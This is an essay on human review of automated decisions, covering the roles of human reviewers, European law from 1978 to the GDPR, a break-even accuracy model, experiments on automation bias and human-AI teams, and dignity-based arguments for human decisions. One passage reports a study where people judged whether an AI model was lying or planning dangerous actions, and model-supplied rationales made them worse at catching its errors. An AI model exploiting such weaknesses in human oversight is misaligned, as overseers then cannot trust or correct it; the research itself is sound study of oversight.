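# Human Review of Automated Decisions: Technical Need or Social Choice

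## What a human in the loop does, and two ways to justify one

Human review of automated decisions means that a person approves, checks or can overturn what a computer system has decided about someone. For example, a benefits office might receive 10,000 claims a month and use software to read each application, compare the stated income with official records, and pay or refuse the claim. Why should a person look at any of these claims?

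One justification for human review is that the person will catch mistakes, so fewer families lose money the office owes them. On this view the reviewer has instrumental value, which comes from the results they bring about. Another justification is that a refusal of support ought to come from a human being, even if the software refuses exactly the right people. On this view a human decision has intrinsic value, which it would keep even if it led to no better results. If the software improves until reviewers no longer catch any mistakes, an office that employs them only for that purpose should stop, but an office that thinks people deserve a human decision has no reason to.

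### Where the person stands

The office's software is an automated decision system, which means software that makes or largely determines a decision about a person. That person, here the claimant, is called the decision subject. The software does not have to use AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), also includes systems that follow predefined rules.

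A human in the loop must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. At the benefits office, all 10,000 claims would wait for a caseworker's approval. With a human on the loop, the software pays and refuses claims by itself while a caseworker monitors it and can step in, for example when refusals in one district double. In review on appeal, a reviewer reopens a decision only after it has taken effect and the claimant has objected. If 300 claimants object in a month, the reviewer reads those 300 files and doesn't see the other 9,700.

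Offices can mix these. The EDPS describes a welfare system that passes a claim to a person when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or when there are signs of hardship that no document proves. It also warns that such handovers may not happen, because software may register high uncertainty but have no way to pass the case on.

Writers define the human in the loop differently. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study by three American law professors, defines the term as a person involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. This includes some people whom others would describe as "on the loop". It also deliberately includes people who achieve nothing, because the professors found that laws regularly put a person into a process without making sure that the person can do the job. *AI under supervision* (2024), from the Berlin internet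 research institute HIIG, uses a broader definition that includes the workers who clean a system's training data.

Some definitions of oversight already assume one justification for it. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that standard, a caseworker who listens carefully to each claimant and explains every refusal, but changes no outcome because the software got them all right, does no meaningful work. Someone who thinks human decisions have intrinsic value would say she did exactly what the office needed.

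### Nine roles for one person

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say what the human in the loop is there to do, and they list nine possible roles. The list is open-ended, and one person often fills several roles at once. The table applies the list to the benefits office and sorts the roles by whether they serve accuracy.

| Role | What the person does at the benefits office | Serves accuracy? |
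|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches wrong refusals, allows for unusual circumstances, counters bias | Yes |
| Resilience | Takes over or halts payments when the software breaks down | Yes, during a failure |
| Justificatory | Gives the claimant reasons for the decision | Only if the reasons help someone expose a mistake |
| Dignitary | Treats the claimant as a person and not as a data record | Not in itself |
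| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Not in itself |
| Stand-in | Shows that the office has done something about the risks of automation | No |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Not in itself |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that the software would otherwise take | No |
| Interface | Helps the claimant use the system and understand its output | Sometimes, through better information |

A person in the corrective role is meant to fix three kinds of mistake. The software may get a fact wrong. It may apply a sound general rule to a case the rule does not fit, as when a medical program assumes that blood transfusions are an option for a patient who is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses them. Or it may reproduce a bias, as when facial recognition misidentifies Black women more often than White men.

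On plain errors, Crootof and colleagues describe a case similar to the benefits office. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes many of them did not check, charged those who failed to reply, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the alleged frauds were wrong. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and an error rate of 44% is still terrible. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

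The powers and information a reviewer needs depend on her role. A reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to justify decisions needs to know how the system reached them but doesn't need the power to change them. A reviewer who is there only to take the blame needs no power at all. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call this person a "liability sponge", someone who bears responsibility for a system she could not control. An office that hasn't decided which role it wants can't tell whether its reviewers have what they need.

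Dignity is harder to classify because the argument has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, having a human decide is itself a mark of respect, and letting a machine settle something important about a person reduces her to an object, however well the machine does it. In the weak form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human decision-maker matters because of what they do, such as taking account of a claimant's circumstances or giving her a chance to contest the result. Software that did those things equally well would satisfy the weak form but could never satisfy the strong one.

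Most of the roles that do nothing for accuracy serve some other end, such as providing a person to hold liable, slowing the process, or paying a caseworker's salary. The strong dignitary argument is the only explicit claim that a human decision is worth having for its own sake. The other roles have to be justified by their results, even though those results have little to do with error rates.

Crootof and colleagues note that people often present job protection as error correction. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers argue that they must review every claim because the software makes mistakes. If mistakes are the real worry, the office could demand better software, which might mean fewer caseworkers and would also remove any errors that caseworkers introduce. But better software would make matters worse for caseworkers who are really worried about their jobs. Saving the jobs may still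 be a good policy, but the public can only weigh it against its drawbacks once somebody has said that this is the aim.

### Four claims that people run together

People who say that "a human must be involved" may be making any of four claims, and each needs a different kind of support.

One way to justify a human reviewer is to claim that the system fails without one. This is a claim about performance, so an office can test it by processing similar claims with and without reviewers and counting the wrong decisions. The answer may differ between systems and may change with the next version of the software. Even if a system fails without people, adding them may not fix it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, as HIIG recounts, the tax authorities combined an AI system for spotting fraud with human oversight, and wrongly told more than 20,000 parents to repay significant sums.

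They may mean that the law requires a person, which anyone can check by reading the statute. Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. The lawmakers may have had any of the nine roles in mind, or none in particular, and a legal duty binds the office even if the reviewers make its decisions worse.

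A third meaning is that a human decision has intrinsic value. This is a moral claim, so it needs a moral argument, and error rates cannot confirm or refute it. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, observes that legal scholars widely agree on keeping humans in control. Some give instrumental reasons, such as the need for someone to bear liability. Koulu sees a more fundamental belief behind these reasons, that the human element is indispensable in itself, which writers seldom explain and tend to present as beyond dispute.

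Finally, they may mean that the public wants a person involved. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, a survey that measures how much each feature matters by having people choose between options whose features vary at random. Adding a human decision to an AI hiring process made respondents about 27 percentage points more likely to choose it. Cutting the system's error rate from 30% to 10% had a similar effect, about 28 points, and the difference between the two effects was too small to tell apart from chance. The respondents' preference for a human decision was strong, but the experiment doesn't show that it was justified.

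The last two claims are the easiest to confuse, because both could be true even if the software were as accurate as any reviewer. But people can want something that has no intrinsic value. Claimants might ask for a caseworker because they expect her to be lenient, or because they wrongly believe the software makes more mistakes than she does. An office might have good reason to respect that wish, but the wish would not show that human decisions are valuable in themselves. Conversely, a claimant with rent due on Friday may prefer an instant automated answer to a human one in three weeks. If the strong dignitary argument is correct, she gives up something of value, even if she doesn't notice or mind. A survey can therefore establish the fourth claim without supporting the third.

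Advocates regularly conflate the two claims. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position*, an article about two researchers at the Canadian university, calls keeping a human in the loop a moral decision rather than a temporary safeguard. But much of its support concerns language models that invent references, biased assessments of medical trainees, and the need for somebody to answer for the outcome. Better models could reduce the first two problems, and the benefits office could make a named manager answerable for its software without having her read 10,000 files a month. The article may still be right that the human role should be permanent, but it needs an argument that would also apply to a system that makes no such mistakes.

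### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

Lawmakers took up these questions long before modern AI. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the European rule to France, where a political scandal followed news of SAFARI, a government plan to link its records on citizens through a single identifier. A government bill of 1976 barred courts and public authorities from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. The version that the Sénat, the upper house, passed in November 1977 (*Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés*, 1977) opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty.

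The Act of 1978 extended the original bill's ban to private decisions based solely on an automated profile of someone's personality. For courts, it also dropped the word "solely", so a judge could not base such a decision even partly on an automated profile.

According to Djeffal, the parliamentary report of 1977 acknowledged that human decisions might be fallible. Its concerns were that decisions would lose their "humane character" and that officials would escape responsibility by hiding behind the computer. These concerns correspond to the dignitary and accountability roles among the nine, and neither depends on the computer being less accurate than a person. The legislators also had in mind a distant prospect rather than machines already in use.

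Few countries copied the French rule until the European Union did. In its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive, the European Commission said it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions important to them. Two years later it added that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", to which an official may attach too much weight. That is an early description of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias is also a problem for the remedy, because requiring an official to be present achieves little if officials defer to the machine.

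The directive that followed in 1995 told member states to grant everyone a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right applied where the processing evaluated matters such as creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work, and the decision had legal or otherwise significant effects. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, recognised that the right's scope depended on the word "solely". Under a strict reading, the right would cover almost nothing, because people write the programs. He proposed that a decision still counts as fully automated if it formally belongs to an official but nobody actively assessed the computer's result. Token review, in which the person in practice does not or cannot change the outcome, would therefore not exempt a decision. Bygrave also suggested that the insult to a person's dignity from being judged by a machine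 might, in some circumstances, itself be a significant effect.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 to replace the 1995 directive, keeps the core of this right in Article 22 and no longer limits it to decisions that evaluate someone's personal traits. It permits solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The European Parliament had asked for a consent exception in 1992, but the Commission rejected it and the directive did not include one. A right that people can waive fits more easily with respect for what they want than with a dignity they hold regardless of what they want. Even after consenting, though, a person may ask for human intervention, give her point of view, and contest the result.

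## When a human reviewer makes decisions more accurate

A reviewer who can change the computer's decisions can correct its mistakes, but she can also overturn decisions that were right. The benefits office's decisions become more accurate only if she does the first more often than the second, which depends on the software as much as on her.

### The break-even condition

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she spoils by changing them. Out of *N* decisions the system gets *e* × *N* wrong, and the reviewer corrects *e* × *d* × *N* of those. It gets (1 − *e*) × *N* right, and she spoils (1 − *e*) × *f* × *N* of those. Errors fall only if she corrects more decisions than she spoils:

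*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the software's errors and changes 5% of its correct decisions to wrong ones. The table shows the effect of her review on a month's 10,000 claims at three software error rates.

| System's error rate | Wrong decisions | She corrects | Right decisions | She spoils | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 8,000 | 400 | +400 |
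| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 9,000 | 450 | −50 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 9,800 | 490 | −410 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but when the system's error rate is 2%, she has only 200 mistakes to find and 9,800 correct decisions that she could wrongly change.

Dividing both sides of the condition by *e* × *f* shows that *d*/*f* must be greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. This reviewer is eight times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. That is enough if the software is wrong 20% of the time, because the ratio then only has to be above four. It would have to be above nine if the software were wrong 10% of the time, and above 49 at 2%. She makes decisions more accurate only if the software's error rate is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 11%. In Michigan, where 93% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, almost anyone who looked at the files would have made the decisions more accurate.

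The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad, which an office may not want to do. Suppose that at the 10% error rate all 400 corrections restore money to families who qualify for it, and all 450 new mistakes are payments to people who don't. Many offices would accept that trade. They can account for this preference by counting wrong refusals and wrong payments separately and weighting each.

A reviewer who ignores the software and decides every claim herself replaces its accuracy with her own. If she is right 85% of the time and the software is right 90% of the time, accuracy falls by five percentage points. She can improve on more accurate software only if she leaves most of its decisions alone and knows which ones to reverse.

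In real offices *d* and *f* vary. A caseworker with twenty minutes for each file will probably catch more errors than one with two minutes. The software also affects both numbers. A reviewer who has just seen 300 correct decisions in a row may read the next file less carefully, and so miss more errors but also spoil fewer correct decisions. If she approves everything, *d* and *f* are both zero and she has no effect on accuracy.

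### What experiments found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a human reviewer does.

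People and software together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. The first comparison applies to an office that decides claims by hand and is thinking of buying software, which should expect an improvement. An office that already has good software and is thinking of adding reviewers should compare the combination with the software alone.

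The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two where people outperformed the AI, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%. To add 17 points to the AI's score, people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, hardly better than guessing, and the combination scored 69%, so people introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

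*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgment, points out that these experiments predate frontier language models and mostly concern simpler classifiers. Their results also vary widely, and almost none of that variation looks like chance, so the average loss of 0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular office.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never told them the right answers. Only ten of the papers included feedback on outcomes. When people got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's output, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better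 of the two alone by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. When people got explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference.

If feedback matters, reviewers in a benefits office will find it hard to learn. The office discovers a wrong refusal only if the claimant objects, perhaps months later, and it may never discover a wrong payment. To provide feedback, it would have to reinvestigate a sample of claims and tell reviewers whether their decisions were right.

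### Why reviewers keep wrong outputs and change right ones

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared the oversight that 41 policy documents from around the world require with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that the vast majority of the research suggests people cannot perform that oversight.

Much of Green's evidence concerns automation bias, which lowers *d* and leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a caseworker overlooks an obvious hardship case that the software did not flag. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice even though other evidence contradicts it. Green cites a study of London police using live facial recognition, who judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. The officers had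 not been told to follow the system, and checking it was part of their job.

Experts are susceptible too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were misled less often but still did much worse than usual.

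People also reject good advice, which raises *f*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that agree with it. Green reports that American judges regularly override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. It is hard to know how many of those overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. But the racial gap at equal scores suggests that reviewers can introduce bias as well as remove it.

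Seven of the 41 documents call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines it precisely, but they suggest that the reviewer should understand the system, consider all the relevant information, and have the power to disagree. Green finds little evidence that any of this improves decisions. Judges already have the power to disagree. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

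Green argues that review is difficult because an office asks its staff to find mistakes in software it bought for predicting better than they do. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. He thinks an office that expects to override its software often should improve the software or stop using it. He would also require public approval for adoption.

His review does include a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare workers screen reports of neglect using a tool that predicts whether a child will end up in care. An evaluation found that the workers overrode many of the tool's errors. The meta-analysis also contains many gains in cases where people alone performed better than the system alone. Green's evidence is a good reason to distrust a policy that assumes reviewers will help, but it doesn't show that reviewers never help.

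### A trial with a failing system

Reviewers might still protect against a system that breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants, whom they call physicians, although 37.5% were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what appeared to be an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had scored 96% in validation, but they had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last.

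In the first block the participants were right 81.45% of the time, but would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. By the condition above, they changed between 9.5% and about 21% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, depending on whether they corrected none of its errors or all of them. At the benefits office, reviewers with the same net effect would increase the number of wrong decisions from 1,000 to 1,855.

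As the system got worse, the participants were more accurate than its recommendations, so they provided some protection. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, they were right 58.33% of the time. Since there were only two possible answers, *d* was about 58%. But in each of the last three blocks, they were less accurate with the AI than people were without it.

The researchers also tested a popular remedy that Green had listed as promising. Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This did not help. In the last block, the participants who decided first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Those who decided first also became less confident in their initial answers as the trial went on, although those answers did not become significantly less accurate. Schlicker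 and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants wrongly doubted themselves instead of the machine.

Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed the drop in reliability.

A hospital would rarely see a system's accuracy fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline might be easier or harder to notice. Participants also had no patient to examine. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the mismatch. Even so, participants who had just heard a recording themselves often changed a right answer to a wrong one, which is a serious problem for any plan that relies on reviewers to catch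 errors.

### Why strengths do not add up

The usual case for a human in the loop begins with a comparison Paul Fitts made in 1951, when he was writing about air traffic control. He listed machines as better at routine and repetition, and people as better at improvising. Engineers call this method MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". By this reasoning, an office can get the advantages of both by combining fast, consistent software with a flexible caseworker.

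Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap. The lists may be accurate, but they describe people and machines working separately, and people work differently with a machine. A caseworker may slow the software down and make its decisions less consistent, while the software's speed leaves her no time to consider each person's circumstances.

One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The plant's instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water still covered the reactor core. The staff took the actions that uncovered the core, which makes the accident look like human error, but although they were able to improvise, they had false information to work from. A caseworker whose screen shows only "refuse, 97% confident" has a similar problem, because the screen leaves out the information needed to check the decision.

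When applying the break-even condition, it is a mistake to assume that a reviewer will catch every error she would have avoided on her own and accept the software's answer whenever it is right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report data showing how far off this assumption can be. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about AI safety, such as whether a model was lying or whether a planned action was dangerous. One AI model was right on 65.3% of the questions. Committees of three people working without AI help were right on 62.5%.

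The people and the model made different mistakes. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the model was right and the people wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues then tested automatic ways to choose between the two answers, across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings. Even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points lower than the better source alone.

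Showing people the model's suggestions did not solve the problem either. In one arrangement, they saw up to three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale. The committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the model got wrong. On questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points, so *f* fell from about 24% to about 16%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. In another arrangement, which split each question into smaller steps, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but people became much less likely to correct the model's errors. An office that tracked only its reviewers' overall accuracy would have counted this second arrangement as an improvement in oversight. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups don't establish that the assistance caused the differences.

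*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) describes mathematically how the amount a team could gain depends on how much its members' errors overlap. If a caseworker and the software both misread the same unusual payslip, her review adds nothing. Shi and colleagues found that a model's errors overlapped less with people's errors than with a second model's, so a person might give a more useful second opinion than another AI.

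### What better models change

A better model has a lower *e*, so the reviewer has fewer wrong decisions to fix and more right ones to spoil. She then has to be more selective to avoid reducing accuracy. Better models may also make her less selective. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

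In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) infer from the meta-analysis that better models may lead to worse outcomes. This goes beyond what the meta-analysis shows, because a combined system can improve as its model improves, even while falling further behind what the model would achieve alone. The study of recruiters is better evidence for the claim, but it is only one study.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The tasks ranged from answering questions about long texts to detecting deception. The model scored 68.9%, and majority votes among the people scored 49.9%. The people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which implies that the model was right where the people were wrong on roughly 28%. The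 best result from combining them was 69.3%, 0.4 points higher than the model alone. The people outscored the model on one test of detecting deception, by one item out of sixty.

These were untrained volunteers, and an experienced caseworker would presumably do better on benefit claims. But models have since improved much faster than caseworkers, so the trend is still unfavourable to reviewers. Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues also both left out the tasks that offices are most likely to automate, those on which the model was already nearly perfect, because people had so little to add there.

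An office could have a person review only the claims the software is most likely to have gotten wrong. Suppose the software gets 10% of the 10,000 claims wrong and can flag 2,000 doubtful ones, of which it got 30% wrong. The reviewer from the table would correct 240 of those and spoil 70, a net gain of 170. If she also reviewed the other 8,000, she would correct 160 more and spoil 380 more, and the office would be back to an overall net loss of 50.

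Dividing cases between a person and the software according to confidence works only if the software is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), dividing fact-checking cases this way produced 90.3% accuracy, better than either the person or the AI alone. The approach worked much less well for Xu and colleagues, because GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* also reports that AI assistance that had once helped raters stopped helping as they became more skilled, and that one form of it made them worse. The paper calls the benefit of combining people with AI a "moving target". An office that tests its reviewers only when it buys the software may be relying on a result that no longer holds after later updates.

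### When the system needs a person

An office has a technical need for a human reviewer when the system makes worse decisions without one and no practical improvement to the software would fix that. This can happen when the reviewer has information the system lacks, when conditions have changed, or when nobody can fully specify the goal in advance.

A human reviewer most clearly improves accuracy when she has information that the software lacks. For example, a claimant may tell a caseworker on the phone that a flood destroyed her payslips and that her employer has closed. The software cannot take this into account, however good it is, because none of it is in the file. A reviewer who sees only the same file may have the same formal role as the caseworker, but she can improve accuracy only by assessing the file better than the software does.

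*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) models the value of asking a person about some factor. In the model, that value depends on how much her judgement varies in ways the AI's output doesn't predict, and on how much that variation matters to the outcome, not on how far she and the AI disagree. If the software consistently scores every claimant's hardship two points too low, the office can add two points without a reviewer. If it gives nearly everyone the same score but a caseworker would distinguish sharply between them, her view is worth asking for.

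They tested this on papers submitted to a machine learning conference, using AI scores on ten aspects such as originality and clarity. Adding human judgements on three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's average review score almost as well as adding them on all ten. An AI had extracted these human judgements from existing reviews, so the method might save less human effort in practice. The test also measured how well the method predicted the reviewers' average opinion, rather than a paper's true quality.

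Changed conditions are a weaker argument for reviewing every case than they seem. Software can make mistakes when cases no longer resemble its training data, for example when a new kind of gig work produces unfamiliar income records. Crootof and colleagues (2023) called algorithms brittle and said that even advanced systems quickly fail when a task changes slightly. Later models handle much more variety, but a model still can't apply a rule that Parliament changed last week unless someone has given it the new rule.

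Suppose such a change pushes the software's error rate from 2% to 50% for a month. The reviewer from the table would correct 2,000 claims and spoil 250, a net gain of 1,750. In a normal month, though, her review results in 410 fewer correct decisions, so it improves accuracy overall only if the software fails in about one month out of five or more. It would be cheaper for staff to reinvestigate 200 random claims each month. They would expect to find about four errors in a normal month and about a hundred after the failure, and could then call in reviewers for every claim. The heart-sound trial supports this division of labour, since few participants noticed the decline in their own cases. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers, who can monitor results across many patients, may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor under time pressure. The office still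 needs people on the loop to monitor the software's results, and it needs to keep their skills in practice so that they can take over when it fails.

The remaining case is a goal that nobody can write down completely. Crootof and colleagues note that contested concepts are hard to translate into code, and that programmers must make many choices to encode even a speed limit. Suppose the law lets the office accept a late claim if the claimant had a "good reason", and a man applies six weeks late because he was caring for his dying father. Until somebody with the authority to interpret the rule decides whether that is a good reason, the software's refusal is neither correct nor incorrect, and the office cannot put a number on *e*. More accurate software would not help, because there is no settled answer for it to match. Once the decision is made, the software may be able to apply it to the next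 500 people who were late because they were looking after a parent, but a person is needed again when a claimant gives a reason that no one has considered.

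## Reasons for a human decision that do not rest on accuracy

Suppose the benefits office's software improves until it decides every claim as well as the best caseworker would, takes account of new facts that claimants supply, and gives clear reasons for each refusal. The office would then have no technical need for reviewers. Involving them would make its decisions slightly worse, because most caseworkers are not as good as the best one. Would claimants lose anything if the software decided alone?

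Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, would let software replace judges once its opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas rejects Volokh's maxim, "consider the output, not the method", arguing that people often have reason to care how a decision is made. For example, someone choosing a husband has reason to choose for herself, even if she believes her parents would choose better.

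That example shows that how a decision is made can matter, but it doesn't settle the case of the benefits office. The bride makes her own choice and lives with the result, whereas a claimant never decides her own claim. A defender of human decisions therefore has to explain why the claimant should care whether a caseworker or a computer decides it.

### Someone to bear the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), defends the strong form of the dignity argument. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

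1. People who make grave decisions about others owe them recognition respect.
2. Giving that respect means bearing the moral weight of the decision.
3. Software cannot bear moral weight.
4. So when software makes a grave decision about someone, she loses something she had a claim to, even if the decision is right.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced the term "recognition respect" in 1977 for the respect that people can claim simply because they are human moral agents. It differs from esteem, which they have to earn. A judge may think a defendant has behaved appallingly and still owe him this respect. To bear the moral weight of his sentence, she has to endorse it as right for this particular man, knowing what it will do to his life, and tell him so. A doctor who reads out a computer's refusal of a life-saving treatment has only reported a decision. Susienka also thinks a decision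 like this should trouble the person who makes it, even when it is correct.

The patient's complaint is that no one took her situation seriously and made a decision. This would be true even if the insurer accepted full legal liability for its software and the software never made a mistake. Her complaint is therefore different from the common worry that nobody will take the blame when a machine is wrong.

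One objection is that AI systems are becoming agents, which would undermine the third premise. Susienka accepts that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she says they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever have these. Her fallback argument is safer because it applies even if a machine could bear the weight of the decision. She asks whether people should pass that weight to an agent that has none of the obligations a doctor has to a patient, or citizens have to each other.

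The second premise is harder to defend. Two judges could pass the same correct sentence in the same words, one feeling the gravity of what she is doing and the other thinking about lunch. The defendant couldn't tell them apart, but on Susienka's account only the first judge would give him what she owed him. Many people would agree that the second judge did something wrong. But no law can make a judge feel the gravity of a sentence, so a right to a human decision wouldn't guarantee what makes the decision valuable. A defender of the premise could reply that the law can at least provide the conditions for it, such as a hearing, enough time, and a caseload small enough for the judge to know whom she is sentencing.

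Susienka doubts that it is enough to let the software decide and give a person the power to override it, because officials will feel pressure to go along with the system and will be distanced from the people affected. If the software is as good as this section assumes, a conscientious official who thinks through every case will also rarely change a decision, so her record will look the same as that of a colleague who signs without reading. An office that wanted officials to bear the moral weight of decisions could not check this by counting how many they overturned, and would have to look at how they spend their time.

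Susienka limits her claim to high-stakes decisions by people, such as judges and doctors, who already have duties to the person they are deciding about. She describes a real loss in these cases, but allows that a society might sometimes accept it, for example to avoid long delays. She also doesn't want to stop people from choosing an AI judge, which they might prefer because human courts have treated people like them unfairly.

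### Reasons, and someone who stands behind them

*Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) compares diagnosing cancer with sentencing a criminal. A patient wants the most accurate diagnosis and has little reason to mind whether a doctor or a program produced it. But a defendant sentenced by a robot judge seems to lose what Tasioulas calls reciprocity among fellow citizens, even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's would be.

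One way to explain the difference between a diagnosis and a criminal sentence is that a diagnosis concerns a fact, since the tumour is there or not whoever finds it, whereas a sentence is something one party does to another on behalf of a community. Medicine involves both kinds of decision, because refusing to pay for the tumour's treatment is much more like a sentence than a diagnosis.

The rule of law requires officials to apply the rules they have announced. In his chapter on AI judges, Tasioulas argues that it matters mainly because it respects people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, which he calls rational autonomy. To respect that capacity fully, an official whose decisions match the law must also be able to give the reasons that led to them, must answer for them, and must apply the law using the same capacity that citizens use to obey it. In his view, software cannot do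 the last two and often fails at the first, so it falls short of the rule of law even if all its decisions match the law.

The requirement to give reasons is met only if those reasons helped produce the decision. An image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was detecting snow in the background. Lex Machina predicts the results of American patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. A program that decided cases that way could be right every time without applying patent law. A second program might then write an excellent legal opinion for each result, but Tasioulas compares such an opinion to fool's gold because its reasons had no part in producing the decision.

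Better technology could remove this first defect. Tasioulas himself mentions older rule-based systems, whose rules people can state in ordinary language. If the benefits office's software refuses a claim because the claimant's income is above the limit, and shows her this, she has the true reason. The argument for a human decider therefore depends on the other two requirements.

A human judge can commit herself to the law and to a particular decision, and the people affected can hold her to that commitment. Tasioulas thinks this answerability has intrinsic value, and points out that litigants may want their day in court even when they expect to lose. He also cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more errors, while she would prefer the algorithm. The offenders' preference alone does not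 show that they are right to want a human judge.

Tasioulas accepts that people would still answer for an AI judge, because people designed it and chose to use it, but says that this is a different kind of responsibility. A minister who adopts a system answers to everyone for its general performance, while a judge answers to one person for one decision. The difference is real, but it matters more in some cases than in others. When Parliament sets an income limit, thousands of families lose support under a rule made without considering them individually, and few people think this wrongs them. An official who applies the limit to a payslip exercises little judgement that the claimant could hold her to account for. But an official who decides whether a man had a good reason for applying late has made a judgement of her own, which he can ask her to explain.

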